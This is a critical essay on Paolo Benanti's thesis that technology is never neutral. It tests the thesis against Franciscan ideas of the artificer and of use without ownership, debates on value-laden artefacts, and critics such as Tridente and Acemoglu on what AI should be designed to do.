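Franciscans of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries also thought about what it is to make something. In *L'artefice nel pensiero francescano*, Salvestrini (2023) traces the idea of the artificer in Bonaventure, Peter John Olivi, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham. The Latin word *artifex* could mean anyone from a potter to a metaphysician. An artificer forms a model in the mind and then produces the thing in matter, much as God knew the ideas of all creatures before creating them.

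The four disagreed about the maker's model. Bonaventure thought that a human maker needs light from God to conceive it, and that the work rearranges what already exists. Olivi held that makers produce new things but not new forms. Duns Scotus did not require divine light, and he judged the beauty of an object as he judged a moral act, by its proportion and by how well its parts fit together. Ockham thought the maker invents a mental picture that is not based on any earlier form. In his preface to the book, Olivier Boulnois concedes that it is hard to find a line of thought common to all four, and that thinkers outside the order shared some of their ideas.

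The image of the artificer supports the claim that technology is not neutral as much as Guardini's definition of power does, since the finished object already carries its maker's purpose. But the friars were interested in how the maker's mind relates to God's and to the work. Benanti's programmers, unlike a potter who plans a jug, keep power over the people who use what they make. In Cremona he said that software has "the power to define reality", because the people who program an object increasingly decide what others can do with it. According to the diocese, he drew on Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of information and control, along with Heidegger and Rawls. He cited no friars, so his argument at most echoes the Franciscan idea of the artificer.

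It also weakens when Benanti turns to AI. Unlike Bonaventure's potter, the makers of a machine that chooses the means no longer have the whole plan in mind.

### Use without ownership

The medieval idea closest to Benanti's example of the licensed phone is the Franciscan renunciation of property, though he doesn't mention it in the talks where he uses that example. Francis's rule of 1223 told the friars to make nothing their own, neither a house nor a place nor anything else. Giving up property was a way of giving up power. According to an early account of his life, Francis's reason was that if the friars had possessions, they would need weapons to defend them.

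But the friars still needed food, shelter and books. The popes dealt with this by separating use from ownership, and from 1245 most of what the friars used belonged to the Holy See. Bonaventure, then head of the order, defended the arrangement in 1269. He argued that people can renounce ownership, possession and usufruct, but nobody can live without simply using things. In 1279 Pope Nicholas III confirmed that the friars used their goods in fact but had no legal right even to use them. They were like dinner guests, who may eat the food but have no legal claim to it. Olivi added that the vow must also limit how much friars use, since otherwise they could live in comfort without breaking it.

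Pope John XXII thought papal ownership of the goods friars used was a fiction. In 1322 he asked who could seriously believe that Rome owned every egg and piece of cheese that a friar ate. He argued that using up a thing destroys it, so nothing remains for anyone else to own. He also objected that the Holy See got no benefit from its supposed property, and he handed most of it back. The next year he declared it heretical to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, even in common. Ockham fled the papal court in 1328 with the head of the order and wrote a long reply. He distinguished a right, which its holder can defend in court, from a permission (*licentia*), which the owner can withdraw, and argued that the friars had only permission.

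All this concerned the Friars Minor. Benanti's branch of the Franciscan family grew out of groups of lay penitents, who could keep their property, so the doctrine isn't straightforwardly his own order's. Comparing it with software is therefore an inference rather than a report of his sources.

The buyer of a phone uses its software on terms set by the owner, much as the friars used goods that belonged to the pope. But the friars chose this condition in order to have no power over anyone, whereas the buyer only wanted a phone and has to give up control to get one. The friars also had all the benefit of the goods, while the pope, as John XXII complained, got nothing from his title. A software company, by contrast, collects the fee and often the data as well. The buyer is better off than the friars in one respect, because contracts and consumer law provide rights that the friars deliberately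 refused.

The friars were still subject to power, however, because they depended on the pope's willingness to remain a passive owner. When John XXII changed the terms, they had no right they could invoke against his decision. A company that alters its software after the sale puts its customers in a similar position.

European judges have since reasoned about software rather as John XXII did about cheese. In 2012 the European Court of Justice held that a company that permanently supplies a copy of a program for a single fee has sold that copy, even if the contract calls the deal a licence, so the buyer may resell it. This weakens Benanti's example a little, because a company doesn't always keep an owner's control by calling a deal a licence. However, the right to resell a program does not allow the buyer to change what it does.

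In Madrid, Benanti said that people without the usufruct of things are slaves, but usufruct was among the rights that Bonaventure's friars were proud to renounce. The two positions are compatible only if people may freely give up a right that nobody may take from them. On that view, the remedy need not be to make everyone an owner. Free-software licences already leave the copyright with the author while allowing everyone to run, change and share the program. Users own no more of the code than a phone's buyer owns of the phone's software, but the author cannot use ownership to govern them.

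## Does his claim need theology, and does it hold?

Benanti's main book on power, *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination", Laterza, 2026), seems to draw little on the friars or on moral theology. Two newspaper reviewers list the thinkers he uses, and neither names a theologian. However, Gaggi (2026), in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, mentions that the book has fifty pages of notes, which may cite theologians.

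The book's thesis is that power has changed its form. Gaggi quotes Benanti as writing that power used to be visible in monarchs, states and institutions, but computational power has no body and is everywhere, in a network or an algorithm rather than a palace. Companies that once boasted of moving computing from IBM's mainframes to everyone now hold far more power than IBM did. The mainframes ran the operations of businesses and governments, while a few platforms now control basic parts of daily life for billions of people.

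In *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, Maffettone summarises Benanti's conclusion as the greatest concentration of power in human history. He is a friendly reader, who wrote the foreword to another of Benanti's books, according to Fondazione Pirelli, and he does not question the superlative. It is hard to believe, because no platform can conscript or imprison its users, as states did to millions of people in the last century. Platforms do have greater reach, though, since no emperor ever had a say in what a billion people read.

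### Excess and control

The book starts from the techno-human condition. Maffettone says Benanti supports the idea with three twentieth-century German philosophers, Max Scheler, Helmuth Plessner and Arnold Gehlen, who asked what sets humans apart from other animals. Gehlen began with the body. As Fondazione San Carlo (2017) summarises him, humans are born early, have a long childhood and very sensitive skin, and can combine movements in a great many ways, all of which leaves us open to the world as no other animal is. Plessner used the term "eccentric positionality" for a related peculiarity, the ability to step back from our own lives and look at them from outside.

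According to Maffettone, Benanti takes from all three the idea that humans exceed their biology, so that cultural evolution overtakes natural evolution. This is a selective use of Gehlen, whose best-known claim is that man is a deficient creature who needs tools and institutions to survive. Benanti had rejected that view in *Avvenire*, where he traced technology to our openness to God, not to a deficiency. The philosophers' ideas allow him to claim that humans exceed their biology without saying where this leads, and an atheist can accept that claim.

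Benanti draws on French philosophers for his account of power. Michel Foucault described how factories, prisons and psychiatric hospitals discipline the people inside them, and Gilles Deleuze thought that control had since moved outside these institutions. A phone, unlike a prison timetable, can still control people when they go home. Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who writes in German, calls the resulting regime "infocracy", or rule through information.

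Maffettone also finds in the book an ethics that starts from Deleuze's "immanence" of life instead of a universal moral law. That would be surprising for a friar, because a philosophy of immanence denies that anything, including God, exists beyond the world. But Benanti may well be using Deleuze's description of control without adopting his metaphysics.

### The lecture at Reggio Calabria

On 11 November 2025 the Mediterranea University of Reggio Calabria gave Benanti an honorary doctorate in law and economics, and he gave a lecture, *The Time is Out of Joint* (2025). The lecture includes, nearly word for word, a passage that Gaggi quotes from the book, and one of its footnotes refers to "the chapter" on the creeds of Silicon Valley, so Benanti was probably working from the book's manuscript.

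Benanti draws most of his argument from two American writers. One of them, Adam Greenfield, describes everyday life as dependent on the phone. People need it to open a door or buy food, and it relies on software and companies that they can't see. Its maps are free and precise, but companies also use them to show people things for undisclosed commercial reasons. Benanti takes from Greenfield the rule that we should judge technologies by what they do, whatever their founders intended.

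David Weinberger distinguished three ways of ordering information. A book can stand on only one shelf, a card catalogue can list it under several subjects, and a digital file can belong to any number of categories. Weinberger thought digital ordering would end the authority of whoever arranged the shelves. Benanti replies that the owners of the machines that do the sorting became the new authorities. He adds a fourth order, in which algorithms arrange people's behaviour and thoughts as well as their files.

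Benanti defines computational power as a computer's capacity to carry out complex calculations, and claims that this capacity translates directly into social control. This is wrong, because a weather service's supercomputer has great computational power but doesn't control anyone. His better argument is that a handful of firms control key points in the supply chain, and so decide who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits.

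His best example is the Kindle, Amazon's e-book reader. On 17 July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* that customers had bought, because the publisher that uploaded them did not own the rights. Amazon refunded customers 99 cents a title, and Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, apologised within a week. Benanti grants that nobody has documented another mass deletion since. But a bookseller who had sold pirated paperbacks could not have taken them back from all his customers overnight.

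Benanti explains the change through Roman law, and here he makes a mistake. He quotes the jurist Julius Paulus on ownership, but the Latin describes a right to use and enjoy *other people's* things while preserving their substance, which is the definition of usufruct. (It is a lucky slip, since the phrase comes closer to describing the holder of a software licence than an owner.)

He cites no theologian. He mentions the Catholic Church only as part of the medieval order that broke apart around 1500. One heading, "Le res novae" ("the new things"), echoes the opening of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on capital and labour, but Benanti doesn't mention the encyclical. Near the end he says people must not give up personal dignity, autonomy or the capacity for transcendence, but he gives no source for this list.

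Benanti's newspaper article *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti* (2026) is as secular as his address to a state university, so tact may not be why he left theology out of the address. In the article, he argues that talk of "democratising" finance hides who gains from it, since a thousand wallet addresses control 40 percent of all Bitcoin. The only thinker he names is Hannah Arendt.

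### From tools to power

Benanti doesn't set out his argument as a proof, but it seems to have four steps:

1. Humans live through tools.
2. They make tools for purposes.
3. Each tool makes some actions easier and others harder.
4. So each tool arranges power among people.

None of this mentions God. Gehlen and Plessner can support the first step, that humans have never lived without tools. This step matters less than one might expect, since a phone would give its maker power even if humans had once lived without tools. If it is correct, though, people have no tool-free life to return to and can only choose between technological arrangements.

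The second step is close to a definition. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, describes an artefact as something people make intentionally and that has a function. A path that travellers wear into the ground unintentionally is an exception, but nobody debates whether such paths are neutral. For the third step, IEET, the website of a think tank on emerging technologies, reports the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies are not always neutral because they change how difficult or expensive our options are.

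Benanti's argument can fail at its fourth step. A tool may change what a person can do without changing their position relative to anyone else. Reading glasses, for example, help a woman alone on an island to read but give nobody power over anyone. The step holds only if the tool helps some people more than others, or lets one person control what another can do.

Many technologies meet that condition. Benanti gave Santolini (2024) a good example, meat grown from animal cells. Any farmer can raise a hen, he said, but cultured meat takes a bioreactor and specialist knowledge, so if it were the only protein available in poor countries, they would depend even more on rich ones. This could happen even if the meat were healthy and its makers meant well.

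But to call that dependence unjust, we need a standard, and the four steps don't contain one. An exporter could look at the same facts and see a good market. Deleuze is not much help either. Maffettone reads him as offering lines of escape from control, but the powerful want to escape too. In the lecture, Benanti cites *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that the technology investor Peter Thiel recommends. *The Sovereign Individual* predicted that information technology would free "sovereign" individuals from government limits. Anyone who objects to that escape has to explain why the people left behind matter.

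In Benanti's theology, dignity and the common good require him to look at an arrangement from the position of those it serves worst. Fondazione Pirelli quotes a line from his book *L'uomo è un algoritmo?* in which he calls human dignity the threshold below which human coexistence must not fall. Theology gives him a reason for that threshold, but a Kantian or a lawyer relying on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could defend much the same one.

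A blog post, *Perché leggere il libro di padre Benanti, dopo l'Enciclica di Leone*, recommends Benanti's *La nuova logica del dominio* as a guide to how computational power works, to be read alongside *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI. This seems the right way to use the two texts, since Benanti can describe that power without theology, and a Catholic reader will look to the encyclical for reasons to limit it.

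### Do only people have values?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts can contain values. For him, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and objects can't endorse anything. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, quotes Pitt's challenge to those who find racism in Robert Moses's bridges, which is to point to the value on a blueprint of an overpass. He argues that the blueprint gives the overpass's height, but it also gives the depth of the roadbed, which nobody calls a value.

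Miller answers with a test under which an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function that serves that value, and nothing else reasonably explains those features. He thinks city benches with high bars between the seats show hostility to the homeless, because the bars stop people from lying down. But a city could reply that armrests help old people stand up. Moses's overpasses probably fail the test, since cost could explain their height. Miller takes the racist motive as given for the sake of argument.

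Heyndels finds Miller's answer unconvincing and argues instead that Pitt finds no values in artefacts because he looks only at a purely physical description of them. Such a description can't describe a bridge as a bridge, because calling it one implies that people built it to do something. We can investigate what an artefact is for, much as biologists investigate the function of an organ, and so find out which values it serves. Heyndels adds that harmful functions nobody intended can count too.

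Benanti needs less than either of them. His claim is mostly about power, and we can observe power without settling where values reside. We know that Amazon could delete books from its customers' Kindles because it did. Even if only Amazon's staff had values, as Pitt would insist, the customers still lost their books.

Pitt also worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own choices. Miller replies that believing in neutrality is just as good an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, admitted exploiting technicians who had no scruples about their work because they saw technology as morally neutral.

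### Nuts and skulls

Benanti sounds like Pitt when he compares AI to a club. In Religión Digital's May 2024 interview, he said that people in caves had to choose whether to open nuts or skulls with a club, and that the problem lies in our conscience, not in technology. A month later he told Santolini that the problem was neither science nor technology but how people use them. Yet in the same conversation he said that an algorithm that grants a loan to one person and refuses it to another is a way of organising power. By the 2025 lecture, he held that even a hammer had never been neutral.

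The club is a worse example of a neutral tool than it seems. Someone with a club can threaten someone without one, and a strong person can do more damage with it than a weak one. The holder's conscience may determine whether he breaks a skull, but people without clubs have reason to fear him before he decides.

The contradiction comes mainly from how Benanti uses the word "technology". Santolini asked him about an Amazonian people who had suffered badly after Elon Musk's satellite company, Starlink, connected them to the internet. Benanti blamed Musk's wish to make money from the connection, which meant getting people to use it as much as possible, rather than the satellites. But he normally counts the social relations around a device as part of the technology, and a business model is surely one of those relations.

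Benanti means only the device when he says that technology isn't the problem, but he includes its owners, prices and rules when he says that technology is never neutral. Both statements can be true, though he doesn't tell his listeners that he has changed the meaning. The broader meaning makes the claim about neutrality too easy to defend, because if "technology" includes the owner's interests, it must serve somebody's interests.

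### True of everything

Pitt similarly complains that it is trivial to say decisions about technology involve values, because all human decisions do. Miller gives the example of engineers choosing between a proven method of casting concrete ceilings and a cheaper one. Whichever they pick, they have weighed safety against cost. But people weigh such things in everything they do, so we have learned nothing about technology in particular.

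Miller replies that technologies last. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving the water and power lines, so passengers must live with what engineers decided generations ago. This reply works for physical infrastructure but fits Benanti's favourite cases badly. He thinks software gives companies power because it doesn't stay fixed.

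Old code can be as hard to change as concrete. Miller notes that in 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. But the subway and the phone give people power in different ways, and we miss that difference if we say only that neither is neutral. The claim becomes useful when we go on to ask who can change a thing once others rely on it. Amazon can change the Kindle, but hardly anyone can change the subway.

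Comparing similar products also helps. In a long footnote to the lecture, Benanti compares TikTok with Douyin, the version the same company runs in China. Both serve short videos that an algorithm selects for each user, but he reports that Douyin's moderation is stricter and reflects state policy. Neither app is neutral, as one would expect, but it is more interesting that one company built two versions of nearly the same product and gave a government more influence over one of them.

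Benanti's claim that technology is never neutral is also stronger than he needs. Heyndels points out that most critics of neutrality take it to mean that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, as Pitt does. A single good counterexample refutes that claim, so the critics can admit that some technologies are neutral. Reading glasses may be one. Benanti could say that technology is often not neutral and keep all his conclusions about phones, e-readers and AI. "Never" is sensible as a rule of inquiry, because it keeps us from presuming that a technology is neutral before someone has looked, but it is unproved as a claim about every object people have made.

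### What should AI do?

Other critics have gone beyond the question of neutrality to ask what should follow from it. Giovanni Tridente did so in May 2026, shortly before *Magnifica humanitas* came out, in *Intelligenza artificiale*, a dossier from the Italian Catholic news site SettimanaNews. He credited algor-ethics with bringing AI into the Church's debates early, but thought that talk of transparency, inclusion and reliability was no longer enough. He called algor-ethics a first exploration and wanted the Church to move from making algorithms ethical to understanding and protecting the human being.

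Tridente is partly writing about Vatican politics. He notes that the best-known figure of the first phase was a Franciscan, whom he doesn't name, and that a Dominican, Eric Salobir, is now behind some of the Church's dialogue with the technology world. Benanti had also already moved well beyond the vocabulary that Tridente finds too narrow, since the lecture deals with property, monopoly and democracy. But the remedy he proposes there is inadequate to these wider problems. He asks for regulation elsewhere, but the lecture describes the power that a few firms hold over billions of people and then ends by calling for a widespread culture of algor-ethics with universities at its centre, which would not by itself have stopped Amazon from deleting the Orwell.

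In Social Europe in June 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu raised the harder question of what people should design AI to do. He was replying to Leo XIV, who wrote in the encyclical that technology is never neutral because it takes on the characteristics of the people who invent, fund, govern and use it. Acemoglu agrees, but thinks the pope didn't go on to answer that question. The industry is trying to build machines that can do everything a person can. Acemoglu argues that four decades of digital automation have already concentrated the gains at the top and eroded middle-skill work. He would prefer AI that extends what workers can do, such as diagnostic tools for electricians and nurses, and he wants antitrust action and public investment to promote it.

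Acemoglu's question applies to Benanti too. Neither a machine that replaces a nurse nor a tool that makes her better at her job is neutral, so knowing that technology isn't neutral doesn't tell a hospital which to buy. Benanti's 2017 proposals for robots that adapt to the people working beside them suggest an answer like Acemoglu's, but he did not return to them at Reggio Calabria.

Acemoglu's preference, too, is partly moral. His economic argument is that humans and machines have such different strengths that making one imitate the other is inefficient, though AI's rapid progress has weakened that argument. He also says that a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty for billions of people in the developing world. Putting their jobs ahead of cheaper services for everyone else is a moral judgement of a kind popes have made since *Rerum novarum*.
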